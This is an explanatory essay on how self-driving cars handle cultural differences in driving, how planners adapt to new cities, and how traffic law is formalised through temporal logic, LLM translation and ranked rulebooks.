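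Sex can matter as much as nationality. In *Gender Effects in Young Road Users*, a survey of young people in several European countries, the scores for driving violations were −0.07 for German men, −0.64 for German women and 0.12 for Italian men. The German men were much closer to the Italian men than to the German women. But Latvian men scored 0.85, so some national differences were larger than the gap between German men and women.

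In *Cross-cultural differences in driver aggression, aberrant, and positive driver behaviors*, a survey of 743 drivers in five countries, every national group except the Russians rated other drivers as more aggressive than themselves.

### What recordings show

Recordings of driving avoid the problem of self-report. Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*, used nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of driving in four cities. They adjusted a standard model of how one car follows another until simulated traffic moved as much like the recorded traffic as possible. The model's desired gap is a minimum distance plus the car's speed multiplied by a headway in seconds. The fourth column gives that gap for a car following another at a steady 5 metres per second (18 km/h).

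| City | Minimum distance | Headway | Desired gap at 18 km/h | Maximum braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1.0 m | 1.5 s | 8.5 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 m | 0.5 s | 4.5 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 m | 0.5 s | 3.5 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Singapore | 2.5 m | 1.5 s | 10.0 m | 1.0 m/s² |

Vasudevan and colleagues rate Boston's drivers the most aggressive, based on acceleration and braking, and say they also tailgate more than Pittsburgh's. But according to the fitted values, a Boston driver in moving traffic wants almost twice as much room as a Pittsburgh driver. Las Vegas has the smallest gaps and the gentlest braking, so it could rank as either the most or the least aggressive of the four cities. A designer who wants a car to be as assertive as the locals would first have to choose how to measure assertiveness.

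Differences between recordings can also reflect traffic jams rather than drivers' temperament. Lu and colleagues compared motorway recordings from Germany, China and the United States. The German cars mostly travelled at 15 to 45 metres per second, and the Chinese and American ones at 0 to 25. They classed a third of the Chinese drivers as "conservative", and this group averaged 2.3 metres per second, or about 8 km/h. These drivers were almost certainly stuck in traffic rather than being cautious, and a careful German driver might have gone just as slowly in the same conditions.

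Lane discipline depends on what else is on the road. *StylePredict* (2020) analysed recorded traffic in the United States, China, India and Singapore. It links weaving and sudden lane changes in India and China to dense traffic in which cars share the road with buses, three-wheelers, motorcycles and pedestrians. A motorcycle leaves room for another vehicle beside it in the lane, so some of this weaving is drivers using the free space. *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* (2018), which recorded 60 drivers over 161,055 km, also warns that models built on Western driving may fit Chinese traffic badly.

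Pedestrians also behave differently between countries. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024) found that participants in Japan walked slightly faster than those in Germany but waited for larger gaps between cars. In Germany, slow walkers chose gaps averaging 6.2 seconds and fast walkers 5.2. A car that relied on predictions from Japan might fail to anticipate a pedestrian in Germany stepping into a smaller gap. The opposite mistake, predicting that someone will cross when they wait instead, would mostly cause delays.

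### The Pittsburgh left and other conventions

Averages like these don't show the habits that visitors notice most. In Pittsburgh, when a traffic light turns green, the first driver waiting to turn left often goes immediately, and oncoming drivers let them. Drivers around Boston also do this, and some people call it the Massachusetts left. Pennsylvania and Massachusetts both require drivers turning left to yield to oncoming traffic. But the habit makes sense on old streets without turning lanes, where one car waiting to turn can hold up everybody behind it until the light changes again.

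A self-driving car can also encounter this habit as the oncoming car. If it pulls away on green at 2 metres per second squared, as it is entitled to, it travels 4 metres in the first two seconds, and a driver who expected it to wait out of local courtesy may be turning across its path. So the car needs to expect early left turns even if its designers never let it make one.

The meaning of flashed headlights varies between countries. In Britain a flash usually means "after you", while in Germany or Italy it often means "I'm coming through". Britain's Highway Code allows drivers to flash only to show that they are there, and warns others not to treat a flash as an invitation. A self-driving car trained on the British meaning could pull out in front of an Italian driver who doesn't intend to stop.

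Some driving conventions cover details that the law leaves open. According to *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (2024), people in Britain mostly expect a driver joining a motorway to speed up, whereas people in Germany clearly prefer slowing down. In China, drivers on a main road commonly slow down to let in traffic from a side road, even though they have the right of way. This is some evidence against the idea that Chinese driving is simply more aggressive.

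### Is it culture?

The reasons for local driving habits matter to a designer. If the cause is the shape of the streets, the car may need only a good map. If the cause is weak enforcement, the habit may disappear once the city installs cameras. The car has to learn the habit from the people who follow it only when it is a real convention.

*Role of culture income level and governance quality on driver behaviours* points out that culture, regulation and income may all be related to how people drive, so national surveys can't separate these causes. Richer countries can afford central barriers, newer cars and better ambulances, which reduce deaths even if drivers are no more polite. Özkan and colleagues suggest that poor infrastructure and unclear enforcement cause conflicts between drivers, and that the resulting stress leads to errors.

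A better test compares drivers from different countries on the same roads and under the same laws. *A Cross “Ethnical” Comparison of the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ)* compared drivers in Qatar who came from Qatar, Jordan, the Indian subcontinent and the Philippines. The Qataris reported the most aggressive behaviour, though on most questions they resembled the drivers from the subcontinent. Habit probably explains some of the difference. But migrant workers who could lose their jobs along with their licences have more reason to drive carefully, or to report that they do.

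Parking by diplomats in New York provided a neater test of whether people carry norms abroad. Until 2002 diplomats could ignore parking fines, and the economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that those from more corrupt countries ran up more unpaid tickets, which suggests they brought the habit from home. When the city began taking away offenders' diplomatic number plates, unpaid tickets fell by about 98 per cent, so such norms may not survive much enforcement. The share of Japanese drivers who stop at crosswalks more than doubled in about four years, which suggests that even deeply cultural driving habits can change quickly.

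Vasudevan and colleagues found that differences within cities mattered as well. A Boston driver, they note, may tailgate in town and drive cautiously on the highway. When they grouped their recordings by behaviour instead of by city, 16 groups gave the best planning results. Planning with these groups also worked better than planning with the four city models in cities that were new to the planner.

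### A planner from Boston in Singapore

Researchers can train a self-driving car's planner in one city and test it in another, an experiment that would be hard to run on people. The usual test on nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, doesn't show how well a planner handles an unfamiliar city, because planners train on both. *CityGen* (2026) therefore proposes training them only in Singapore and testing them only in Boston.

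*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) did the reverse. The planner's paths were on average 0.61 metres from the human drivers' paths in Boston, and 1.06 to 1.32 metres from them in three districts of Singapore. The collision rate rose from 0.01 per cent in Boston to 0.10 per cent in Queenstown and 0.51 per cent in Holland Village. Queenstown and Holland Village are neighbouring districts with the same traffic law, so national culture can't explain the fivefold difference between them. But collisions are so rare in this test that a few awkward scenes might explain it.

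Training on local recordings recovers much of the performance a planner loses in a new city. In *RoCA* (2025), further training in Singapore cut one Boston-trained planner's error from 1.06 to 0.79 metres, and its collision rate from 0.28 to 0.20 per cent, in scenes where the car had to turn.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a planner can adapt to a new city without recordings of local driving. A planner trained in Boston reached its goal in 42 per cent of simulated Singapore scenes. It then practised against copies of itself on Singapore's map, with local speed limits and traffic density. It earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 points each for colliding and for leaving the road. After this practice, it reached its goal in 87 to 94 per cent of scenes. Failures from leaving the road fell from 36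 to 0.9 per cent of scenes, and collisions fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that most of the difference between the two cities is in the map, including which side of the road to drive on, because a planner that learned from an equal number of Singapore recordings succeeded in only 55 per cent of scenes. By that comparison, learning in the wrong city lowered the Boston planner's success rate by about 13 percentage points, and the rest of its failures came from too little practice in any city. Giving the planner Singapore recordings as well as the map helped only modestly. Wang and colleagues list local conventions as something a map can't capture, and their measure of realism doesn't directly assess horns or courtesy signals.

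A planner can also fail in new places within a country where it has trained. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) tested one in three new places in Aichi, the Japanese prefecture that includes Nagoya, where it had done some of its training. Its planned path strayed sideways from the line of the starting lane by an average of at most about 5 metres on a research campus and in a suburb, but by 32 metres in an open park. Training on just 20 scenes from the suburb cut the average for the three places from 12.4 to 6.9 metres on a separate set of scenes. This drop is weak evidence of better driving, because a car that barely moves also scores well on this measure. When Li and colleagues tried similar training on the nuPlan cities, the sideways error fell but the planner drove worse in simulation.

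Recordings from other countries can also help. *DeepUrban* (2026) added scenes from Munich to nuScenes and improved predictions on nuScenes by up to 44 per cent, which suggests that much of driving is the same everywhere.

### Fitting safe distances to local traffic

Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) suggests that each country could set its own parameters for RSS, the company's model of safe distances. Researchers have begun to take these values from recordings of traffic. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites work that chose safe distances using highD, the German motorway recordings that Lu and colleagues also used. An industry project described in Arizona Commerce Authority's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* aims to find representative values for American drivers. *SafeCast* uses different settings for highways and cities, and the type of road may matter more than the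 country.

Fitting RSS to a city's usual driving can make the required gap too short for an emergency, as the values for the four nuPlan cities illustrate. Suppose a designer used each city's maximum braking as the hardest braking to expect from the car in front. Suppose also that both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and that the rear car continues at that speed for one second before braking at 4 m/s². With Boston's figure of 3.5 m/s², RSS requires a gap of about 8 metres. With Las Vegas's figure of 0.5 m/s², it requires no gap, because a car braking that gently would take 100 metres to stop. If a child ran out and the driver in front braked at 8 m/s², the rear car would need a gap of about 16 metres in either city.

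Vasudevan and colleagues didn't propose using their numbers this way. Everyday braking varies by place, but the hardest possible braking depends mainly on tyres, brakes and the road surface.

### What companies do before entering a country

Waymo starts with human drivers. In London, it had people drive its cars for about two months to learn what its policy head called the "nuances", especially zebra crossings, according to Eastern Eye's *Waymo fleet trains on London's unique streets ahead of driverless taxi rollout*. By April, when the cars began driving themselves with trained specialists behind the wheel, Waymo had collected data from tens of thousands of miles on London roads and used it to train the software in a simulated London (Waymo, 2026). Its co-founder said the core driving software was "generalizing very well", according to Semafor's *Waymo pilots autonomous cars in London*.

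Waymo has taken longer in Tokyo, where drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu began collecting data in April 2025. It plans to open a service there in 2027 that will grow to 100 cars. Japan currently requires a human in the driver's seat, according to The Business Times' *Waymo to start Tokyo robotaxi service next year in Asia push* (2026). Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* says its cars have "learned the streets like a local". Many Japanese drivers drive past people at crosswalks, but Waymo's cars presumably haven't learned to do this.

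Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, describes in *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) how it took one model to 90 cities in 90 days without retraining it for any of them. The company had no earlier data from 14 per cent of those cities and only sparse data from another 47 per cent. By early 2026 the total had passed 500 cities, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve. People supervised the driving, and the number of cities doesn't show how often they had to take over.

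Wayve's software did poorly at first when the company took it from Britain to the United States. It improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving, and 40-fold after another 400 hours, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. So the change of country mattered a great deal, but a few weeks of data made up for most of the difference. Training on British, American and German data together also worked better in each country than training on local data alone, Autonomous Vehicle International reports. On motorways, Lu and colleagues similarly needed little local data. They split a German driving model into a part common to all drivers and a part specific to the culture, and could refit the cultural part to China with 1.33 per cent of the Chinese data.

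Baidu, whose Apollo Go robotaxis started in mainland China, has been testing in Hong Kong since late 2024, where traffic keeps to the left.

### Should a car copy a dangerous habit?

Since Mobileye began testing in Jerusalem, its co-founder Amnon Shashua has argued that self-driving cars should fit in with local traffic. The Times of Israel's *The car passing you on a Jerusalem road may be self-driving* quotes him calling purely defensive cars "completely useless". In GearBrain's *Watch Mobileye's autonomous car push through traffic as assertively as a human*, he calls the city notorious for aggressive driving and says that a car there has to make quick decisions "like a local driver". Predictability is perhaps a better argument for this than his worry about traffic jams, because other drivers plan around what cars in their city usually do, and a car that follows the rulebook instead can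 surprise them.

But a habit that is predictable to the people who share it can still endanger everyone else. In the Pittsburgh left, a driver turns left just as the light turns green, ahead of oncoming traffic. The oncoming driver agrees to wait, or at least can refuse. But a pedestrian crossing the street that the car is turning into may get a walk signal at the same moment, and neither that pedestrian nor a visitor from Ohio who pulls away on green has agreed to the custom. Tailgating is dangerous even where it is common, since a car needs as much room to stop in Jerusalem as in Zurich.

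These are reasons for a minimum safety standard that stays the same everywhere. Mobileye (2018) described a design that tries to combine such a standard with assertive driving. One part of its software proposes assertive, human-like actions, and a separate part approves or rejects them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that crashes caused by bad decisions would become rare if every driver kept to the RSS limits. However, Mobileye also invites each country to adjust those limits to its driving culture, which gives much less protection from bad local habits.

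A self-driving car's predictions about other drivers should be as local as possible, so that it allows for drivers who turn left early in Pittsburgh and doesn't treat a flash of headlights in Italy as a signal to pull out. There is much less reason for it to adopt riskier gaps and speeds because local drivers do. Driving more cautiously than them would make its journeys longer, perhaps much longer in a city like Jerusalem. It could still copy habits that require only courtesy or time, such as letting in traffic from side roads in China.

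A large fleet may also change local driving habits. If self-driving cars always wait for drivers who turn left early, more drivers will probably do it, including in front of human drivers who don't wait. But fleets could also calm traffic. In an American experiment published in 2018, about 20 people drove round a circular track until stop-and-go waves formed, and one computer-controlled car among them smoothed out the waves. The experiment changed how people drove for a few minutes, which is much easier than changing their habits.

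A self-driving fleet may have its greatest influence on how fast other people drive. Suppose one car in twenty on a single-lane road is self-driving and keeps to the speed limit. About two drivers in three will have at least one such car among the 20 ahead of them, and if nobody can overtake, they will keep to the limit too. If the fleet instead matched local traffic that was speeding, its own cars would appear in the recordings used to train the next planner, as further evidence that speeding is normal there.

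## Can traffic law be written as rules a machine can follow?

A self-driving car that learns from local drivers also picks up their offences. The obvious alternative is to write traffic law into its software, and Nevada already requires self-driving cars to obey its traffic laws. In 2022, Motional, which was running a robotaxi service in Nevada, and Kontrol, which makes software that checks whether a car is driving legally, published an experiment on how far those laws determine what a car should do. A team from each company separately translated the same two Nevada rules into formal rules.

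They chose one rule that calls for judgement, on yielding at intersections, and one that contains numbers, on turn signals. Both teams used the same template to record each rule's purpose, the conditions where it applies, and a logical statement that is true whenever a car complies. For a speed limit, the statement would be that the car's speed is at or below the limit at every moment.

### Defining "yield"

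The first rule requires drivers to yield to a vehicle that has already entered the intersection from another road. Suppose car B has entered an intersection from the side and car A is about to cross it. A formal version of the rule has to define yielding using only the two cars' movements.

To do that, it needs a conflict area, the part of the road that both cars will use. The statute allows at least two readings of this area. If it is the whole intersection, A must wait at the edge until B has left. If it is only the patch where the two paths cross, A may roll forward while B is still passing through.

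A also has to decide before B gets to that patch, so the rule needs a way to predict B's path. No standard method exists, and many companies develop their own. Two cars with the same definition of yielding could therefore apply it differently in the same situation.

The last missing detail is a time margin. Suppose A crosses first, and B reaches the patch two seconds after A has left it. A has complied if the formal rule's required margin is 1.5 seconds, but has failed to yield if it is three. Traffic engineers have measured this interval since the 1970s to study near misses, but the Nevada rule gives no value for it. The rule also doesn't specify who yields when two cars arrive together.

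### A rule with numbers in it

The teams translated the turn-signal rule differently, although it looked easier. It requires drivers to signal continuously for at least the last 100 feet (30 metres) before a turn in a business or residential district, and for at least 300 feet (91 metres) elsewhere. Kontrol kept to the text, which sets no maximum, so its version would let a car signal for a mile before turning. Motional also tried to capture the rule's purpose, and added a maximum distance taken from other sources. In general, Motional's formal rules were broader and more restrictive than Kontrol's.

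The wording also causes problems that no human driver would notice. The rule applies to anyone who turns "from a direct course", which, read literally, could include following a bend. A car that turns onto a block shorter than 100 feet and has to turn again at the end can't comply. If a car changes its route 50 feet before a corner, it breaks the rule by turning there.

Outside business and residential districts, Nevada requires drivers to signal for 300 feet before a left turn. This may conflict with another Nevada rule, which forbids driving more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane (a middle lane that drivers going either way use for left turns) before turning left. If a program treats moving into the lane and turning out of it as two separate changes of course, it must fit 300 feet of signalling for the turn into at most 200 feet of lane. A human driver would leave the indicator on throughout.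 Software can do the same, but only after somebody has decided that signalling before entering the lane counts towards the turn.

The teams concluded that even these two rules could be interpreted in so many ways that their two versions might not be representative. They listed the places where interpretations could differ instead of comparing their translations in detail.

### A stop sign in temporal logic

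Researchers often write traffic rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. It adds operators such as "always" and "at some earlier moment" to the "and", "not" and "if … then" of ordinary logic. Metric temporal logic can also express durations.

At a German stop sign, drivers must stop and give way. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translate the duty to stop roughly as follows:

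G( (passing the stop line ∧ at a stop sign ∧ ¬ working traffic light) ⇒ O( G[0, 3 s] (line in front ∧ standing still) ) )

G means "at every moment", O means "at some earlier moment", and G[0, 3 s] means "at every moment of the next three seconds". The other symbols are "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒). So whenever the car passes the line at a stop sign and there is no working traffic light, it must earlier have stood still for three seconds with the line in front of it.

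Each phrase inside the formula needs its own definition. The line is "in front" if it is less than one metre ahead, and the car is "standing still" if it is moving at no more than 0.1 metres per second, which allows for measurement error. A car that waits 2.9 seconds breaks the rule, and so does one that stops 1.2 metres short of the line. German law only requires drivers to stop, so Maierhofer and his co-authors chose the numbers themselves and list them as settings that a user can change.

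They tested the formula on recordings from two German intersections, where about 90 per cent of vehicles complied. But most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign, and these counted as compliant because an "if … then" statement is true when its condition never arises. Of the vehicles that did pass one, roughly a fifth or more must have broken the rule, mainly by rolling slowly over the line.

Maierhofer and colleagues define giving way using the same elements as in Nevada. Under their definition, a car endangers another if it leaves the conflict area less than a second before the other enters, or enters less than half a second after the other leaves. A car also endangers another if it is in the conflict area, less than 15 metres ahead, while the other brakes at 1 metre per second squared or more. Software checking a recording can look up where the other car was a second later, but a planner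 has to predict it. The formulas also assume a clear view and leave out pedestrians, cyclists and buses.

### Filling the gaps in German law

Motorways are simpler, because they have no crossings or pedestrians. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated a set of German motorway rules into temporal logic in four steps. They extracted each rule from statutes and court decisions, restated it in precise everyday language that lawyers could check, defined the terms, and combined them into a formula. They argue that traffic law is vague partly because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, whereas a self-driving car records what happens around it. This is a good reason to want more precise definitions, but the law doesn't contain them.

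Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, had the same problem with German dual carriageways. The table shows some of the values the two teams used.

| Idea in the rules | Value | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Braking abruptly on a clear road | More than 2 m/s² | Maierhofer |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less | Maierhofer |
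| Impeding the flow of traffic | Driving at least 54 km/h below the speed that conditions allow | Maierhofer |
| Passing slow traffic on the right at "slightly higher speed" | Less than 20 km/h faster | Maierhofer |
| Overtaking at "substantially higher speed" | At least 10 km/h faster | Esterle |

By these values, a car going 15 km/h faster than its neighbour is both slightly and substantially faster. The two phrases apply to different manoeuvres, so the values don't contradict each other, but the overlap shows how loosely the wording constrains the numbers. The 10 km/h figure at least comes from German courts, which had set it for lorries. Esterle and his co-authors found no value for cars, so they used the same one.

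They found nothing for other terms. German drivers may stop keeping to the right when traffic is dense enough, but the law gives no density threshold a car could use. Esterle and colleagues count the vehicles within a certain radius, while Maierhofer's team counts slow vehicles ahead in the same lane. The same road could therefore count as dense under one definition but not the other.

They also found two rules that conflict. When a lane ends, German drivers in the next lane must let vehicles join one at a time, like the teeth of a zip. But traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has the right of way over traffic joining it, and the law makes no exception for the zip rule. A driver who isn't let in may not force their way in, and after a crash courts often divide the blame. A translator can't remove this conflict without deciding which rule takes priority, which is a job for lawmakers.

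Human drivers often break the formal rules. Maierhofer's team checked more than 2,500 vehicles recorded on German motorways, and only about 37 per cent obeyed every rule, so a car that obeyed them all would stand out. About 78 per cent kept to the speed limit and 63 per cent kept a safe distance. The formula for safe distance assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, so at 130 km/h it requires only about 14 metres behind a car travelling at the same speed. German driving instructors teach learners to leave 65 metres.

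People who translate traffic law into rules for a machine can't avoid making assumptions, but they can write them down. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, link each manoeuvre a car may perform to its legal source and to the assumptions behind it. For example, a developer might assume that an adult crossing outside a zebra crossing will wait for the car. A child might think pedestrians still have right of way there. If the car later hits a child in that situation, an investigator can find the assumption that failed and see who made it.

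### Translation by language model

Translating laws by hand takes experts a long time, and they must repeat the work for every country and every amendment. Researchers have therefore tried using large language models. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes an early system, TR2MTL, which used GPT-4 to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic with an accuracy of 72.91 per cent. The rules came from German law and the Vienna Convention, the treaty behind many national traffic codes.

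In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules that German courts had worked out for the solid white line into Prolog, a programming language made up of logical statements. One rule forbids drivers to cross the line to turn left into a driveway, while another lets them cross it when it marks the edge of the carriageway. Before the model wrote any code, the prompt had it list who may do what and when, then describe the scene, including facts the rule takes for granted, such as that the line separates opposing traffic.

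It translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. When the researchers gave it 19 worked examples instead of those steps, it got 12 right, or 11 if they had first rewritten the rules in simplified English. With so few rules, a difference of three or four could easily be luck.

The mistakes are more informative than the score. In one case, the version working from examples turned a lane for going straight *or* turning left into a lane for doing both at once. All three versions failed on a rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The four-stage version captured many exceptions, but it didn't consistently record which rule takes precedence when rules conflict. The model often translated a phrase like "safe distance" into a term called "safe_distance" with no number attached, which matches the law but gives a planner nothing it can use. Newer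 models would surely make fewer logical errors, but they can't extract a number that isn't in the law. As long as a quarter of the translations are wrong, an expert has to check all of them, because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong.

A self-driving car also needs to retrieve the laws that apply to its current situation. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and labelled each with the situations it covers, using 227 tags such as "T-intersection". They tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small language model, could assign the tags. Unaided, it found nearly all the right ones, but only 19 per cent of the tags it chose were correct. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, for instance, the model often added "crosswalk". After the researchers trained a short piece of extra input for each tag, 76 per cent of the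 model's choices were correct, and it still found 95 per cent of the tags that applied. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80.

Given the right provisions, the model wrote out what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of road features. Its answers scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, compared with 0.23 and 0.15 without help. These scores measure how many words the answers share with the experts' versions. "Yield to the bus" and "do not yield to the bus" share most of their words, so a high score doesn't guarantee a correct legal answer.

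Jian and colleagues also built a monitor that compares a car's movements with these requirements as it drives. They tried it on 20 self-driving systems in a national competition in China, on real roads with simulated traffic added. Seventeen of the 20 made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing a double yellow line. More than half failed to yield properly to others with priority, including pedestrians at marked crossings. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. The entries came from research institutions, and the organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so the results don't show how often commercial robotaxis break the law. The researchers' explanation, which is plausible, is that many systems represent other road users as objects to avoid hitting but don't represent who is entitled to go first.

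### Rulebooks

Even if every rule were translated well, the planner would still need a way to resolve conflicts between rules. Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving company that later became part of Motional, proposed one in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019). A rulebook is a set of driving rules ranked by priority, each with a measure of how badly a trajectory breaks it.

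How a violation is measured matters because the car will sometimes have to break a rule. If obeying the speed limit scored 0 and speeding scored 1, a car that had to exceed the limit would have no reason to exceed it only slightly. Censi and his co-authors suggest multiplying the time spent above the limit by the greatest excess. If the limit is 45 km/h, ten seconds above it with a top speed of 50 km/h scores 50, and ten seconds with a top speed of 65 km/h scores 200. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook has no forbidden trajectories, so the planner can pick the least bad option even when all of them are terrible.

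Some pairs of rules may not be ranked against each other. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less than y does.

The paper illustrates this with an obstacle in the car's lane and four possible trajectories. The car can stop behind the obstacle (a), squeeze past within its lane (b), cross the lane boundary to leave more room (c), or do the same with a wider detour (d). In the table, 1 means the trajectory breaks the rule.

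| Rule | a: stop | b: squeeze past | c: cross the boundary | d: wider detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't get blocked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep clear of obstacles | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the path short | shortest | second | third | longest |

Suppose the designers rank "don't get blocked" highest and "keep the path short" lowest, with the clearance and lane rules in between, unranked against each other. Stopping is then the worst option, because only it breaks the top rule. Crossing the boundary beats the wider detour, because it is shorter and otherwise the same. Squeezing past can't be ranked against either of them, because it breaks the clearance rule, they break the lane rule, and neither rule outranks the other. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a regulator can set the rankings that matter and leave the rest to the manufacturer.

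To drive, the car needs a complete ordering of its options from best to worst. If its designers rank lane-keeping above clearance, the order is b, c, d, a, and the car stays in its lane and passes close by. If they rank clearance above lane-keeping, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the lane boundary. The nuTonomy planner behaved the same way under each ranking in a test with a stationary vehicle.

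Ranking the rules gives designers an alternative to banning the car outright from crossing the double yellow line beside a broken-down lorry or assigning a penalty for crossing it. If the rulebook ranks getting past an obstruction above staying in lane, the car may cross the line as soon as it finds the lane blocked, provided it breaks no higher rule, such as the one against collisions.

### One base, many countries

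Much of traffic law is similar everywhere, so Censi and his co-authors propose a shared base rulebook that each region extends with its own rules. They prove that three kinds of change never reverse a preference the base has settled. A region or manufacturer can rank two rules the base left unranked, combine rules of equal rank into a single score, or add a new rule below all the existing ones.

In practice, an international rulebook might rank avoiding collisions at the top. A country would add its traffic rules below that, and a manufacturer would add rules for comfort and progress below those. The lower layers would still matter because, in ordinary traffic, many trajectories avoid collisions and so tie on the top rule. A country that ranked one of its own rules above a shared one would lose the guarantee.

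The car can also learn some of the numbers in its rules from local driving. In the obstacle example, a company could set the minimum distance for the "keep clear" rule using recordings of how much room drivers leave in a given city. According to the paper, the car can adapt to local habits without compromising safety, even if somebody tampers with the data, because the safety rules still take priority.

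This is a sensible way to divide fixed rules from local ones, but the guarantee is only as good as the top rule. If that rule counts only actual collisions, a car in a city where drivers pass cyclists with 40 centimetres to spare could learn to do the same. It would break no safety rule until it hit someone, even though a cyclist who wobbled could be run over. To prevent that, the top rule would have to count the risk of a collision.

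### When a centimetre decides

If the top rule measures risk, a car that puts safety first again has reason never to leave its parking space. The lower rules only break ties, and hardly any two trajectories carry exactly the same risk, so those rules would almost never apply unless someone chose a threshold below which risk counts as zero.

A strict ranking also can't weigh a small breach of one rule against a large breach of another, because it considers how badly a rule is broken only when comparing trajectories on that same rule. If the minimum clearance is one metre and clearance outranks lane-keeping, a car that could pass with 99 centimetres of clearance inside its lane will swing half a metre over the boundary to gain the last centimetre. With the opposite ranking, it will pass 5 centimetres from a parked van to avoid touching the line.

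Rules about fault create a more serious problem. Censi's team simulated a car that was travelling at 9.5 metres per second (34 km/h) and could brake only gently. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down before impact. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that were the car's fault above avoiding those that weren't, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed. Censi's team present the second ranking as capturing the idea behind RSS. Applied strictly, it would make a car choose a severe crash caused by another driver over a slight scrape that was its own fault.

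Designers can soften these results by giving two rules the same rank and combining their measures in a weighted sum. If clearance and lane-keeping had equal weight in the example above, missing one centimetre of clearance would count for less than crossing the line by half a metre, and the car would stay in its lane. But the weighted sum is again a cost function, on a smaller scale, and designers must decide how much breaking one rule counts against breaking the other. In another of the paper's tests, on changing lanes near a junction, altering one such weight changed the car's path.

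### Who sets the order?

In 2019, NuTonomy's software used about 15 rules to drive in a limited area. Censi and his co-authors estimated that covering all of the traffic law in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, including rarely needed ones such as not scaring farm animals. Even if human safety always comes first, eleven other groups can be ranked in nearly 40 million ways. Most of those rankings would be absurd, but traffic law seldom indicates which of the sensible ones is right, because each rule is usually written as if it were the only one that applied.

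The nuTonomy engineers wanted an informed public debate, followed by national or global regulations that set the priorities concerning safety and liability. Manufacturers would choose the rest. That split seems reasonable, but the boundary isn't obvious. For example, how much room to leave a cyclist could be treated as an implementation detail, even though it affects how much risk the cyclist bears.

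Even a complete ranking would not settle what some legal phrases mean, because the text doesn't define them. In Nevada, a driver entering a highway must yield until it is possible to proceed with "reasonable safety". To encode this rule, a company has to supply its own definition of safe, perhaps RSS with a chosen set of parameters. Whether it is safe to proceed may also depend on how quickly the car reacts, so the same manoeuvre could be legal for one company's car and illegal for another's. Many people would object to that, since they expect everyone on the road to follow the same rules.

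### Governed or guided by rules

The legal scholar Henry Prakken, who examined this problem in 2017 using Dutch traffic law, argued that self-driving cars should be rule-guided rather than rule-governed. A rule-governed car does whatever the rules require. A rule-guided car takes the law into account alongside social conventions, people's goals and common sense, which sometimes override it. Such a car would cross a solid line to get round a fallen tree, as a sensible driver would. Prakken added that even a rule-guided car needs a specification of what the law requires in order to weigh it against other considerations.

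Rulebooks fall somewhere between the two. The car may break a rule to satisfy a higher-ranked one, and some of the rules can come from convention or ethics. But the car must always follow the ranking, and it can't detect when it is in a situation its designers didn't anticipate. A human driver can, and that ability is part of what the drafters of traffic law rely on when they write "reasonable".

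Governments could take over some of the translation. In Britain, the self-driving company Five AI proposed a digital version of the Highway Code. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, replied that it might be desirable but would be "extremely difficult to produce". They later recommended a forum where companies and government could discuss how to adapt the rules.

Singapore went further in January 2019, when it published Technical Reference 68 (TR 68), a set of provisional national standards for self-driving cars. Working groups from industry, research institutions and government agencies wrote it over about a year (Land Transport Authority, 2019). The first part, since revised as *TR 68-1:2021* (Singapore Standards Council, 2021), covers basic driving behaviour. It makes some rules of the road more precise and sets out how to handle "non-transferable rules", which make sense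 only for people. For example, a self-driving car doesn't have to look in its rear-view mirror before changing lanes, though presumably it still has to know what is behind it.

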